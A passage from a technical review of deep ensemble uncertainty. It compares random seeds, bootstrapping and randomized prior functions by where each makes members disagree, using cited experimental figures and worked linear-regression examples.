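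Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, tried to find such orderings for five ResNet-20s trained on CIFAR-100. They blended the weights of all five in random proportions. Before reordering, the blend was 68 percentage points less accurate than the members. After they reordered all five networks jointly, it was still 41 points less accurate.

Whether the conjecture is true matters little for an ensemble. Reordering a member's units doesn't change its predictions, so moving every member into one basin this way would leave their disagreement unchanged. But if the conjecture is true, the separation of basins can no longer explain why the members differ.

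Networks in different basins can compute the same function, as the swapped units show. Separately trained networks do compute different functions, but the evidence for this comes from comparing their predictions, not from the loss barriers between them.

Predictions can also change along a path with no loss barrier. Fort and colleagues built a low-loss path between two solutions and found that accuracy stayed fairly constant along it while the predictions changed. Garipov and colleagues combined the network at one end of such a path with one 40% of the way along, and this pair was as accurate as an ensemble of the two ends. A barrier is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two networks to differ in function.

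Draxler and colleagues compared the test images that their networks misclassified and found that the overlap between two solutions was at most 70%. They present this as proof that the solutions are distinct, which it is, since identical functions would overlap completely. But if errors were independent, the expected overlap would equal the error rate, which was between 5% and 12% for these networks on CIFAR-10 and between 24% and 40% on CIFAR-100. Typical pairs shared less than the 70% maximum, but that maximum shows that two networks can be different functions and still have most of their errors in common.

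### How diverse a single basin can be

Lion and colleagues tested the claim that networks within one basin cannot be as diverse as networks in different basins. Frankle and colleagues had found that copies of a network stay in one basin if they separate late enough in training. Lion and colleagues therefore trained one ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 for 40 of 190 epochs (passes through the training data), made five copies, and finished training each with a different data order. The ensemble of five copies correctly classified 75.92% of the test images, compared with 78.15% for an ensemble of five networks trained from different seeds.

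A second experiment used distillation, training each copy partly on the true labels and partly on the probabilities given by one member of an ordinary deep ensemble. Blending the copies' weights confirmed that they still ended in one basin, but their joint accuracy rose to 77.56%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, distillation raised the single-basin ensemble's accuracy from 59.83% to 62.61%, almost matching the 62.85% of an ensemble trained from different seeds. On artificially corrupted images, the distilled ensembles were about as robust as ordinary ones.

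Not all of this improvement comes from diversity, because distillation also made the individual networks more accurate. Lion and colleagues checked for this by applying distillation to ordinary deep ensembles as well. It improved those ensembles very little, and they concluded that better individual training was unlikely to explain their result. Their figures for CIFAR-100 also allow a comparison between ensembles whose members are about equally accurate:

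| Five ResNet-20s on CIFAR-100 | Average member | Ensemble | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different seeds | 73.44% | 78.15% | 4.71 points |
| One basin | 73.53% | 75.92% | 2.39 points |
| Different seeds, distilled | 75.20% | 78.42% | 3.22 points |
| One basin, distilled | 75.33% | 77.56% | 2.23 points |

Without distillation, the single-basin ensemble achieved about half the gain of an ensemble trained from different seeds. When both were distilled, it achieved about 70%. A single basin therefore contains much of the useful variety, though the total accuracy of 77.56% makes the recovery look more complete than it was. The gap was clearer with vision transformers. On CIFAR-100, the distilled single-basin ensemble reached 58.70%, while the ensemble from different seeds reached 59.88%.

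This does not contradict Fort and colleagues, who sampled around a fully trained network, whereas Lion and colleagues let their networks separate after about a fifth of training. They found that earlier separation gave more diversity but weaker connectivity. The distilled networks also had to learn from the members of a real deep ensemble. Lion and colleagues found no way to build an equally good single-basin ensemble without first training networks in other basins, so using different seeds remains the practical choice.

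### How often members repeat each other's mistakes

Accuracy doesn't measure whether all members agree on the remaining errors. Hepburn and colleagues examined this on CIFAR-10 using average wrong agreement, the share of comparisons in which two members give the same wrong label. They also measured how often two members were both wrong but gave different labels. Dividing the first figure by the sum of the two gives the share of joint errors on which the members agreed.

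| Network | Same wrong label, one basin | Same wrong label, different seeds | Agreement when both err, one basin | Agreement when both err, different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 19.7% | 10.5% | 81% | 56% |
| VGG | 19.6% | 11.2% | 82% | 60% |
| Fully connected | 24.5% | 18.5% | 60% | 47% |

For the ResNet and VGG networks, members from one basin gave the same wrong label nearly twice as often as members with different seeds. The difference was smaller for fully connected networks. Hepburn and colleagues suggest this may be because these networks' weights are nearly orthogonal even within one basin.

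The design probably exaggerates the effect of the basin. To make the single-basin ensemble, the researchers trained two copies of a network from the same initial weights on separate halves of the data, then blended their weights in different proportions. All its members were therefore mixtures of the same two networks, which would make them unusually alike in any basin. The networks in the comparison ensemble were each trained separately. That ensemble was also more accurate (78.2% against 72.2% with ResNets), and average wrong agreement tends to fall as accuracy rises. Agreement on joint errors is less sensitive to accuracy, and it was also higher in the single-basin ensemble.

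The figures for different seeds matter more for an ordinary deep ensemble. When two ResNets with different seeds were both wrong, they chose the same label 56% of the time. Random choices among the nine wrong labels would have matched 11% of the time. Starting from different weights removed much of the agreement on wrong answers, but left it far above chance.

### What the landscape cannot explain

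The geometry of the loss landscape reasonably explains why training from different seeds works better than sampling around one solution. Small changes to a trained network mostly leave its function unchanged, whereas a new seed repeats the early part of training, when small differences can still lead to a different solution. The results of Frankle and Lion both fit this explanation.

The loss landscape cannot explain why networks from different seeds share blind spots, because its height depends only on the training examples and contains no information about the right answer to a new input. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the networks from every seed relied on the simplest feature. Loss barriers between those networks, if there were any, would not have changed how they classified an image on which that feature was misleading.

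The landscape also contains solutions that training from different random seeds does not seem to reach. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a small example with two good solutions that no reordering of units can join by a barrier-free line. They infer that when separately trained networks can be joined this way, it is because the training procedure is biased towards compatible solutions, not because of a property of the architecture.

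## Bootstrapping

The members of an ordinary deep ensemble train on the same examples, so they share a loss landscape but start at different points on it. Bootstrapping trains each member on a random resample of the data, which gives each one a different loss landscape. Fort and colleagues describe the bootstrap as the original inspiration for deep ensembles. In deep networks, however, it usually lowers accuracy, and it cannot add kinds of examples that the dataset lacks.

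### Drawing a resample

In bootstrapping, each ensemble member trains on its own set of n examples, drawn at random with replacement from a dataset of n examples. The same example can therefore appear more than once in a member's set.

Each pick misses a given example with probability 1 − 1/n. The picks are independent, so

P(the member never sees the example) = (1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.368

Each member therefore trains on about 63.2% of the distinct examples. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is about 31,600 images, and the other 18,400 draws are repeats.

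Training on a resample is the same as multiplying each example's loss by the number of times it was picked, which is 0, 1, 2 or more and averages 1. These loss weights don't have to be whole numbers. Jain and Bates mostly used a Dirichlet distribution, which gives random positive weights with a fixed total, so that no example is dropped.

### What the variation represents

Bradley Efron introduced the bootstrap in 1979 to estimate how much a result depends on which sample was drawn. Ideally, a researcher would collect many new datasets and repeat the calculation on each. The bootstrap imitates this by treating the dataset as the whole population and drawing new samples from it with replacement. For example, the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 12 have an average of 6. Changing a random seed leaves that average at 6, but the averages of resamples have a standard deviation of about 1.9, which roughly estimates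 how much the average would vary between new samples of four.

Ordinary deep ensembles don't capture the variation that comes from training on a finite dataset because, as *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) points out, the resulting error is the same for every member.

Bagging, which averages models trained on resamples of the data, worked very well for decision trees, which classify an input by applying a sequence of simple tests. The standard procedure always builds the same tree from the same data, so changing the seed adds no diversity. A slightly different dataset can change the first test, and therefore every test after it. Trees built from resamples are individually worse, but as Abe and colleagues recount, they differ enough for their average to beat a single tree.

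### Results with deep networks

*Why M Heads are Better than One* (Lee, Purushwalkam et al., 2015) compared three kinds of ensemble. The first varied only the seed, the second gave every member the same initial weights but a different resample, and the third varied both. The ensembles had four members on the CIFAR datasets and five on ImageNet, where the paper tested the CaffeNet and Network in Network architectures. The table gives each ensemble's test accuracy.

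| Data | One network | Seeds | Resamples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 80.7% | 78.4% | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.2% | 66.5% | 62.1% | 61.7% |
| ImageNet, CaffeNet | 56.8% | 59.9% | 57.5% | 57.4% |
| ImageNet, Network in Network | 58.9% | 64.1% | 55.0% | 60.5% |

Adding resampling to an ensemble that already varied the seed cost between 1.8 and 4.8 percentage points of accuracy. (The 55.0% may be a misprint, since Lee and colleagues write that every ensemble beat its single network.)

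They also measured the share of images on which at least one member was right. Every member was wrong on the remaining images, so the share of those images is an upper limit on how often all members can give the same wrong answer.

| Every member wrong | Seeds | Resamples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.4% | 24.5% | 24.8% |
| ImageNet, CaffeNet | 29.6% | 30.4% | 30.4% |
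| ImageNet, Network in Network | 26.4% | 32.2% | 27.1% |

Resampling did not reduce this share on any dataset. The networks trained on resamples were individually less accurate, so the unchanged share on CIFAR-10 suggests that their errors overlapped somewhat less, but only enough to offset the extra errors.

Bootstrapping replaced 37% of the distinct examples in each member's training set with repeats, and either the missing examples or the repeats could have lowered accuracy. Lee and colleagues separated the two effects by training CIFAR-10 networks on 31,500 distinct images with no repeats. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so they attributed the drop to the missing images. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained every member on the whole dataset because, they said, deep networks usually do better with more data.

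Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, tested whether missing examples were the only problem with resampling. Even after adjusting for the share of distinct examples, they found that bootstrapped ensembles did no better than simpler baselines. They doubted that randomizing the data is a useful source of uncertainty in deep learning at all.

Positive weights keep every example in the training set, but they still reduce accuracy. In the experiments of Jain and Bates, they lowered the average accuracy of single networks from 83% to 80% on CIFAR-10 and from 55% to 51% on a version of ImageNet with very small images. This is probably because uneven weights waste data. A weighted average of n noisy measurements, with random weights of either kind, is about as noisy as a plain average of n/2 measurements.

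Jain and Bates also separated the disagreement due to the data from the disagreement due to the seeds. For CIFAR-10, they drew 25 sets of weights and trained 25 networks with different seeds on each set. The figures below give the disagreement due to the data as a percentage of the disagreement due to the seeds.

| Task | Positive weights | Ordinary resampling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11% | 24% |
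| ImageNet, small images | 30% | not tested |
| News articles | 37% | 47% |
| Skin lesions | 66% | 61% |

The choice of data mattered most in the skin-lesion task, perhaps because there were only 900 training images and the researchers trained just a small network on top of fixed features. But a small dataset doesn't always have this effect. With only 5% of the CIFAR-10 images, the data still contributed only 21% as much as the seeds.

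The case against bootstrapping isn't settled. In *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) object that Nixon and colleagues tested only small ensembles on data with little noise and judged each prediction separately. They report that bootstrapping helps when the amount of noise varies between inputs.

Resampling should help large networks less than it helps trees. Networks trained from different random seeds already differ, so resampling adds less diversity. Abe and colleagues also point out that large classifiers are confident and correct on most inputs, where making the members differ more can only worsen their average prediction. Small models are unsure or wrong more often, so diversity can correct more errors.

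*Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* describes a variant that avoids the loss of accuracy. It trains an ordinary deep ensemble and keeps its prediction unchanged. The members then repeat a small part of their training on simulated data, and the resulting changes in their predictions give an estimate of the uncertainty that the original spread left out. But the method assumes that the errors due to the dataset and to the training run are both centred on zero, and a mistake that the training recipe would make on nearly every dataset violates that assumption.

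### What every resample has in common

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, call this kind of systematic mistake "bias" and argue that methods based on the spread of predictions cannot measure it. Their example is a deep ensemble trained on a curve that oscillates rapidly at one end, where the data contain almost no noise. Regularization kept the members from following the oscillations. Their predictions differed little there, and their estimates of the noise in the data included the misfit. Resampling the points would probably have made the members differ a little more, but the same regularization would still have smoothed all their predictions.

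A resample can contain only examples from the original dataset. If the dataset has no photograph of a camel lying down, no ensemble member trains on one, however many resamples the developer draws.

The same is true of a spurious correlation that holds throughout the data. A member trained on a resample minimizes

w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and wᵢ is its weight. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, the background rule can bring every ℓᵢ practically to zero, and the total is then practically zero whatever the weights are. No resample gives a member a reason to prefer the animal's shape.

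### When resampling creates dissent

Resampling can make a real difference when an answer depends on a handful of examples. Suppose k of the n training examples belong to a rare subgroup, such as cows on sand. Each pick misses the whole subgroup with probability 1 − k/n, so

P(a member sees none of the k examples) = (1 − k/n)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵏ

Now assume that a member answers correctly on the subgroup if it was trained on at least one of the examples, and that all other members give the same wrong answer. Five members then disagree when some were trained on at least one of them and others on none, which happens with probability 1 − e⁻⁵ᵏ − (1 − e⁻ᵏ)⁵.

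| Examples of the subgroup, k | A member sees none | Five members disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 89% |
| 2 | 14% | 52% |
| 3 | 5% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.02% |

Disagreement is likely with one or two examples but almost never happens with ten, even though ten out of a million is still very few.

Under the same assumption, an ordinary deep ensemble would see all k examples and answer correctly every time. Resampling creates disagreement by making some members wrong, and for k = 1 it makes the majority wrong 26% of the time. The disagreement is still a useful warning that the answer rests on very little evidence and might have been different with another sample.

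Resampling is more clearly useful when the rare examples cause the mistake. If a single photograph of an unusual wolf is mislabeled "dog", every member of an ordinary ensemble may memorize it and call similar wolves dogs. With bootstrapping, 37% of members never see that photograph. If those members answer "wolf", the members of a five-model ensemble disagree 89% of the time, and the system can ask a person instead of making the error without warning.

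A kind of input that makes up one in n of the population has a 37% chance of being missing from a dataset of n examples. If it is missing, no resample contains it, so bootstrapping does not make the ensemble members disagree about it. Bootstrapping can therefore flag a rare kind of input that the dataset happens to include once, but not an equally rare kind that the dataset happens to miss.

Seeing a rare example also doesn't guarantee that a network learns from it. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's model, members would agree on the wrong answer even if their resamples contained exceptions to the shortcut.

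Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how often single examples matter in practice. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training images, which is close to the 63% in a bootstrap resample. For each training image, they compared the networks that had seen it with those that hadn't. For 1,298 test images, about 2.6% of the total, accuracy depended significantly on exactly one training image. These are real cases of k = 1, and the test image usually looked like the training image it depended on.

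Most of these effects may be weaker than those assumed in the table, since Feldman and Zhang counted any rise of at least 15 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. If seeing the example raises this chance from 60% to 75%, and there is only one plausible wrong label, two networks trained on all the data would disagree 37.5% of the time, and two bootstrapped networks about 42%. The count also covers only training images that helped, so it does not show how often a mislabelled image misleads every network, although Feldman and Zhang did find mislabelled images among those that networks had memorized.

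Retraining only the last layer on each resample would take much less compute, but it probably wouldn't reveal this kind of dependence. When Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all the data and then retrained just its last layer on each subset, they could no longer detect the memorized examples. Most of the memorization evidently happens in the earlier layers.

The developer must also decide what counts as one example. If 20 scans of a rare condition all come from one hospital, resampling individual scans practically never removes all 20, so the members won't disagree about anything peculiar to that hospital. Resampling whole hospitals, which statisticians call a cluster bootstrap, would remove them from about a third of the members (0.9¹⁰, or 35%, with ten hospitals). The members might then disagree about a pattern that only one hospital's data support, but they would still have no information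 about hospitals that contributed no scans.

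## Randomized prior functions

Bootstrapping cannot make ensemble members disagree about a kind of input that the dataset lacks. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proposed a source of disagreement that does not come from the data. Each member gets its own random network, which is never trained, and the two outputs are added together. This guarantees some disagreement on many unfamiliar inputs, but the disagreement does not indicate whether the members' common answer is right.

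### A frozen network in every member

A member with a randomized prior function outputs

f(x) + βp(x)

where f is an ordinary trainable network, p is a random network whose weights never change, and β is the prior scale, a number that the developer chooses. For each member, the developer does the following:

1. Draw random initial weights for f.
2. Perturb the training data, either by adding noise to the labels or by bootstrapping.
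3. Draw a random network p and freeze it.
4. Train f so that the sum f + βp fits the perturbed data.

Suppose the label of a training example is 5, and βp is 2 at that input for one member and −1 for another. Training moves the first member's f towards 3 and the second's towards 6, so both members' outputs move towards 5. Where there is enough data, the members agree, apart from the effect of the perturbations. Far from the data, training has not made f compensate for βp, so the members' outputs can differ.

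The method is still used, usually with bootstrapping, and the combination is called Ensemble+. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) uses 100 small networks, each with a prior function of the same architecture, and calls bootstrapping and prior functions crucial for improving on plain ensembles. *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (2024) objects that the separate priors can add many weights, and that nobody has proved performance guarantees for the method with deep networks.

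### An agent that has never seen a reward

Osband and colleagues had reinforcement learning in mind, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Each ensemble member estimates how much future reward every action will bring. If the agent has only ever received zero reward, every resample of its experience also contains only zero rewards. All the members may then learn to predict zero everywhere, even in situations the agent has never encountered, so the agent has no reason to explore them.

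With prior functions, the estimates in new situations are random instead of zero. If a member's estimates for two actions are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the higher of the two is 0.56 on average. An agent that follows these estimates will therefore expect some reward in unfamiliar places and visit them.

The same thing happens in ordinary regression. Osband and colleagues fitted small networks to eleven points between x = −1 and x = 1, with a label of 5 at the last point and 0 at all the others. An ensemble whose members differed only in random seed had almost no uncertainty anywhere. Bootstrapped members disagreed to the right of the last point, because some resamples leave that point out, but hardly at all to the left of the first, where every nearby label was 0. Prior functions add uncertainty where these ensembles lack it.

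### Exact posterior samples in linear regression

The method has an exact justification for linear models. Suppose that y = θᵀx plus normal noise with variance σ², and that before seeing any data one believes each weight in θ to be normally distributed with variance λ. Bayes' rule turns this prior into a posterior, the distribution of θ given the data. Osband and colleagues show that the following procedure draws a sample from the posterior. Add fresh noise of variance σ² to every label to get ỹᵢ, draw random weights θ̃ from the prior, and find the θ that minimizes

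sum over i of [ỹᵢ − (θ̃ + θ)ᵀxᵢ]² + (σ²/λ)‖θ‖²

The sum θ̃ + θ is then an exact posterior sample. The term θ̃ᵀx corresponds to the frozen prior function, and θᵀx corresponds to the trained network.

With a single weight of prior mean 0, λ = σ² = 1, and one example with x = 1 and label y, the posterior has mean y/2 and variance 1/2. The procedure minimizes (ỹ − θ̃ − θ)² + θ², which gives θ = (ỹ − θ̃)/2, so the sample is θ̃ + θ = (ỹ + θ̃)/2. Its mean is y/2 and its variance is (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2, which match the posterior. Half the variance comes from the noisy label and half from the random prior, so leaving out either one would make the ensemble overconfident.

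A second version of the procedure replaces the frozen function with a penalty on the distance between the trained weights and the random draw. It uses ‖θ − θ̃‖² in place of ‖θ‖² and fits θᵀx alone to the noisy labels. Deep ensembles that use this penalty are called anchored ensembles, which Pearce and colleagues developed for estimating uncertainty. The two versions are equivalent for linear models but not for deep networks. An anchor constrains a very large number of weights and may have only a weak effect on the output, whereas a prior function acts on the output directly. A prior function also leaves the initial weights free to be chosen for efficient training, while anchoring to the initial weights means they must also serve as the draw from the prior. Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018) similarly argue in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* that the usual normal prior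 on weights does little to constrain a network's output away from its data.

### Tests of exploration

The first experiments used an N × N grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and falls one row at each step, moving either left with no penalty or right with a penalty of 0.01/N. It earns a reward of 1 only if it moves right every time, for a total of 0.99 after penalties, and every other policy earns zero or less. An agent that explores at random needs on the order of 2ᴺ attempts to find the reward, or about 10¹⁸ for N = 60.

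Osband and colleagues trained ensembles of 20 members on grids up to N = 60, with at most 500,000 attempts. For each attempt, the agent chose one member at random and followed its estimates throughout. Bootstrapping, with or without anchors, did much better than random exploration on small grids, but only the ensemble with prior functions worked on the large ones. Its learning time grew roughly as N³. Changing the anchors' strength had little effect, but the choice of β mattered a great deal, and β = 10 worked best.

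In the second task, the agent had to swing up a pole hanging from a cart and balance it near the centre. It received a small penalty for moving and a reward only when the pole was upright. The ensemble with prior functions learned the task, and no other method tested ever achieved a positive reward. When β was too small, the agent ended up keeping still. When β was large, the agent took longer to learn because it needed more data to outweigh the prior. Prior functions also made a large difference in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which hundreds of steps can separate one reward from the next, although that experiment had only three runs per setting.

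These experiments test exploration rather than caution. The agent in the grid succeeds if at least one of its 20 members predicts a high value for a new state, and an unnecessary visit uses up one attempt and produces data that correct the estimate. A system that defers to a person needs disagreement to be high where the majority is wrong and low elsewhere, and Osband and colleagues did not measure whether it was.

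New cells may also be unusually easy to recognise in the grid. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) points out that every cell in a similar grid has its own input, so almost any random function distinguishes visited cells from new ones. In the paper's tests without rewards, an ensemble with prior functions explored a maze well but gave little benefit in the grid or with a simulated running robot. The grid result is surprising given the earlier success, but these tests used a different learning algorithm and measured the share of states visited.

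### Disagreement that training cannot remove

In principle, f could learn to cancel βp everywhere, and the members would then agree after all. How far this can go has an exact limit. In training on a fixed dataset, f is affected only by the values of p at the training inputs X. Hold those values fixed, along with the seed of f and the noise added to the labels. The trained f is then fixed as well, but p can still take different values at a new input x. The total variance is never smaller than the average variance that remains, so

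variance between members at x ≥ β² × average of Var[p(x) | p(X)]

This holds for any labels, architecture and training procedure, as long as the developer draws p independently of everything else. But it describes an infinitely large ensemble, so five members may still agree by chance.

Ciosek and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks*, proved a closely related theorem. Their procedure trains networks to imitate random priors at the training inputs and uses the squared error of the imitation elsewhere as the uncertainty. The theorem assumes that the priors come from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. If h is the trained imitation of p, then

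average of [p(x) − h(x)]² ≥ posterior variance at x

The posterior variance is the uncertainty that would remain for an ideal Bayesian who had the same prior and knew p(X) exactly. The proof is that h depends on p only through p(X), so it cannot predict p(x) better than the best guess based on p(X), and the average squared error of that guess is the posterior variance. A poorly trained h only makes the estimate larger. Ciosek and colleagues also show that the estimates converge to zero as the amount of data grows.

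"Conservative" here means no more confident than this ideal Bayesian, who may be badly wrong. If the prior favours smooth functions and the true function jumps between two training inputs, the theorem still holds, but the uncertainty at the jump may be far too small.

### Random network distillation

The procedure of Ciosek and colleagues resembles random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced for exploration. One random network stays frozen, and a second is trained to copy its outputs on the training inputs. The squared copying error at a new input serves as the uncertainty estimate. The method doesn't use labels or make predictions for the original task, so a separate network has to make them. The method needs much less computation than an ensemble.

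It is nevertheless closely related to an ensemble with prior functions. If all the training labels were zero, each member's f would learn to output −βp on the data, and the member's total output at a new input would be f's error in copying −βp there.

*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for infinitely wide networks of the same architecture, half the expected squared copying error also equals the variance between members of an ordinary deep ensemble at every input. If the networks have K outputs, half the average squared error has the same probability distribution as the sample variance of K + 1 members. In a small test with ten training points, the two became closer as the networks became wider. How the two measures are related in networks that learn new features remains an open question.

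The copying error doesn't depend on the labels, so the equivalence also shows that disagreement in this limit measures only how new an input is.

### Prior functions in very wide networks

In the linearized model of very wide networks described earlier, adding a prior function to a randomly initialized ensemble member changes its output before training from f₀ to f₀ + βp. Training treats this sum exactly as it would treat f₀ alone. The average prediction is still A(x)Y, but in the variance formula, the covariance of the untrained outputs changes from K to K + β²Kₚ, where Kₚ is the covariance of the prior functions.

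If p has the same architecture and initialization as f, then Kₚ = K, and the variance at every input is multiplied by 1 + β². With β = 3, the variances are ten times as large, but the inputs' ranking by variance doesn't change, so raising the threshold for human review tenfold would flag the same inputs as before. In this limit, only a prior with a different covariance can change which inputs have the highest variance.

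He et al. designed a prior function that makes the trained members of a wide ensemble exact posterior samples. The variance of an ordinary wide ensemble doesn't match any Bayesian posterior, because its untrained outputs have covariance K while training follows the kernel Θ. They add a frozen function with covariance Θ − K to each member, which brings the total covariance to Θ. They proved that, in the infinite-width limit, these ensembles are never more confident than ordinary ones. The average prediction is the same, so any mistake the members share remains, with a wider spread around it.

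In tests with networks of practical size, this helped under some shifts:

- For flight delays in 2008, networks trained on the earliest flights did slightly worse than an ordinary ensemble on the flights that came next, but better on later ones, as the data drifted further from the training set.
- With networks trained on handwritten digits and tested on a mixture of digits and letters, the error among predictions with at least 60% confidence was more than 15% lower than for ordinary ensembles or ones with Osband's priors. The error rate on digits alone rose by about 0.2%.
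- With networks trained on CIFAR-10 and also tested on house numbers, there was no clear difference in the error at a given confidence.

### When the members agree anyway

The lower bound on disagreement is useful only if p(x) remains uncertain once p(X) is known. Suppose every prior is a straight line and there are training examples at two different inputs. Two points determine a line, so Var[p(x) | p(X)] is zero everywhere. If f is also linear, it cancels the prior, and the members agree at every input for any value of β.

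Real priors can come close to this. Diaz-Bone and colleagues trained ten members on clusters of points, with small random networks as priors. These priors were nearly linear over the whole range, and the members' disagreement collapsed between the clusters, as in an ordinary ensemble. When the researchers used sums of cosines with random frequencies as priors instead, the members continued to disagree between the clusters.

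Cosine priors have a length scale ℓ that controls how quickly they vary. For the type used in that experiment, scaled to have a variance of 1, if the prior's value is known at one training input, its remaining variance at a distance r from that input is 1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²). This is 1% of the original variance when r is a tenth of ℓ and 63% when r equals ℓ. The choice of ℓ therefore determines how far an input must be from the data before members disagree. This makes sense only if distance between inputs reflects similarity, and Diaz-Bone and colleagues acknowledge that such simple assumptions may be inadequate for high-dimensional inputs.

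**A prior may barely respond to the feature that changed.** Izmailov and colleagues showed that regularization makes trained networks ignore pixels that were constant in training. A frozen prior p keeps its random weights on those pixels, so an error code in the black border of a scan changes p by a different amount in each member. This is an advantage, but the change may be tiny. If p is a random weighted sum of all the pixels, changing 100 pixels in a 224 × 224 image has only about 4% of the effect of changing every pixel by the same amount. A random prior responds to the size of a change, not its medical importance. If p receives only the output of layers that all members share, it cannot respond to anything those layers discard.

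**The prior scale β may be wrong.** Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, analyzes the effect of scale in linear models with more weights than examples. If the initial weights have standard deviation α, the variance between trained members at x is α² times the squared length of the part of x that lies outside the directions covered by the data. For an ideal Bayesian whose prior has standard deviation τ, τ² replaces α². The ensemble's variance is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², which can be far above or below 1. In Young's simulations with 60 weights and 20 examples, the two variances matched only when α equaled τ. Adding a frozen linear prior whose weights have standard deviation 1 would raise α² to α² + β², so β can make up for initial weights that are too small, but the developer has to know what τ should be to choose β.

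Choosing a large β to be safe has drawbacks. On familiar inputs, f has to learn −βp as well as the answer, and whatever it fails to learn shows up as disagreement and causes false alarms. On unfamiliar inputs, the priors add random errors that averaging only partly removes. If p has standard deviation 1 there and f does not compensate, averaging five members with β = 10 leaves an added error with standard deviation 10/√5, or about 4.5. In reinforcement learning, the estimates also serve as training targets, so the prior adds noise to the targets. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that training separate networks on the reward and on the prior made the estimates more accurate.

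He and colleagues likewise found that changing the scale of the labels relative to the frozen function could improve performance on shifted data but worsen it on familiar data, or the reverse. Ordinary validation data show only the performance on familiar data. To set β for a system that has to defer, a developer also needs some shifted examples with known answers, or a justified estimate of how large the errors could be.

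**Random priors can fail to reveal a mistake that all members share.** Suppose every f gives the same wrong label on an unfamiliar image, with a logit 8 higher than the right label's. If the priors change this gap by a random amount with standard deviation 2, each member switches to the right label about 0.003% of the time, so five members almost always agree on the mistake. With a standard deviation of 8, each switches 16% of the time, and the five disagree 58% of the time. But they would also disagree 58% of the time on an equally unfamiliar image where every f is right by the same margin. Raising β therefore makes the system flag more unfamiliar inputs whether f is right or wrong, and it catches more shared mistakes only in proportion to how many of these inputs it flags.

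Prior functions don't help when the right answer changes for inputs that still resemble the training data, as happened with sepsis alerts during Covid-19. On those inputs, every f has learned to cancel its prior and reproduce the old answer. The ideal Bayesian in Ciosek's theorem would be just as confident in that answer, so an ensemble can satisfy the theorem and still give no warning.

Including both situations in the training data doesn't restore the disagreement if the inputs don't distinguish them. Young trained eight networks on a problem in which the answer to the same question was 1 with a probability of either 10% or 90%, depending on a hidden coin flip. Learning the result of the flip would have removed 0.53 bits of uncertainty. During training, disagreement fell from 0.33 bits to 0.0005 bits because every network learned to predict 50–50. Frozen priors would probably not have prevented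 this, since the training data covered the question and each f could learn to cancel its prior there. The 50–50 prediction does show that the answer is uncertain, but a system that monitors only disagreement would not trigger a request for help.

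## The three sources compared on the same problems

Random seeds, bootstrapping and randomized prior functions all make ensemble members disagree, but on different inputs. A regression with two features shows where each method does this and is small enough to work out by hand.

### A regression with one unseen feature

Suppose y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + noise. The noise has variance 1, and the developer gives θ₁ and θ₂ independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1. There are 100 observations, all at the input (1, 0). They contain a lot of information about θ₁ and none about θ₂.

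Bayes' rule adds precisions (1 divided by the variance), so the precision of θ₁ rises from 1 to 101, while that of θ₂ stays at 1. The correct standard deviation of the prediction is therefore 1/√101 (about 0.0995) at the familiar input (1, 0) and still 1 at the unseen input (0, 1).

Now let each ensemble member fit the data with the usual penalty on large weights, called weight decay, by minimizing

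sum over i of (θ₁ − yᵢ)² + θ₁² + θ₂²

If S is the sum of the 100 labels, the solution is θ₁ = S/101 and θ₂ = 0. Every seed leads to this solution, so the members agree exactly on every input and predict 0 at (0, 1). Bootstrapping changes S from member to member, which gives a nearly correct spread at (1, 0), but θ₂ is still 0 in every member.

In a linear model, adding a random prior amounts to pulling each member's weights towards its own random draw (a, b), which changes the solution to θ₁ = (S + a)/101 and θ₂ = b. The standard deviation across members at (0, 1) is now 1, which is correct, but at (1, 0) it is only 1/101, a tenth of the correct value. Adding fresh noise of variance 1 to each member's labels raises the variance at (1, 0) to the correct value, (100 + 1)/101² = 1/101.

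| Source of variation | Spread at (1, 0) | Spread at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct posterior | 0.0995 | 1 |
| Seeds | 0 | 0 |
| Bootstrapping | about 0.099 | 0 |
| Random priors | 0.0099 | 1 |
| Random priors and noisy labels | 0.0995 | 1 |

Networks can show the same gap. In the regression test by Diaz-Bone and colleagues, an ensemble that combined different seeds with bootstrapping lost its spread between clusters of training points.

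Without weight decay, seeds matter in this regression because θ₂ keeps its initial value in each member. The spread of the members' predictions at (0, 1) is therefore the standard deviation of the initial weights, which act as an accidental prior. With weight decay, θ₂ shrinks gradually towards zero, so the disagreement also depends on when training stops.

No method improves the average prediction at (0, 1), which is 0 or very close to it in a large ensemble. If θ₂ is 5, the random priors correctly make the prediction look uncertain, but its error is five times the ensemble's spread.

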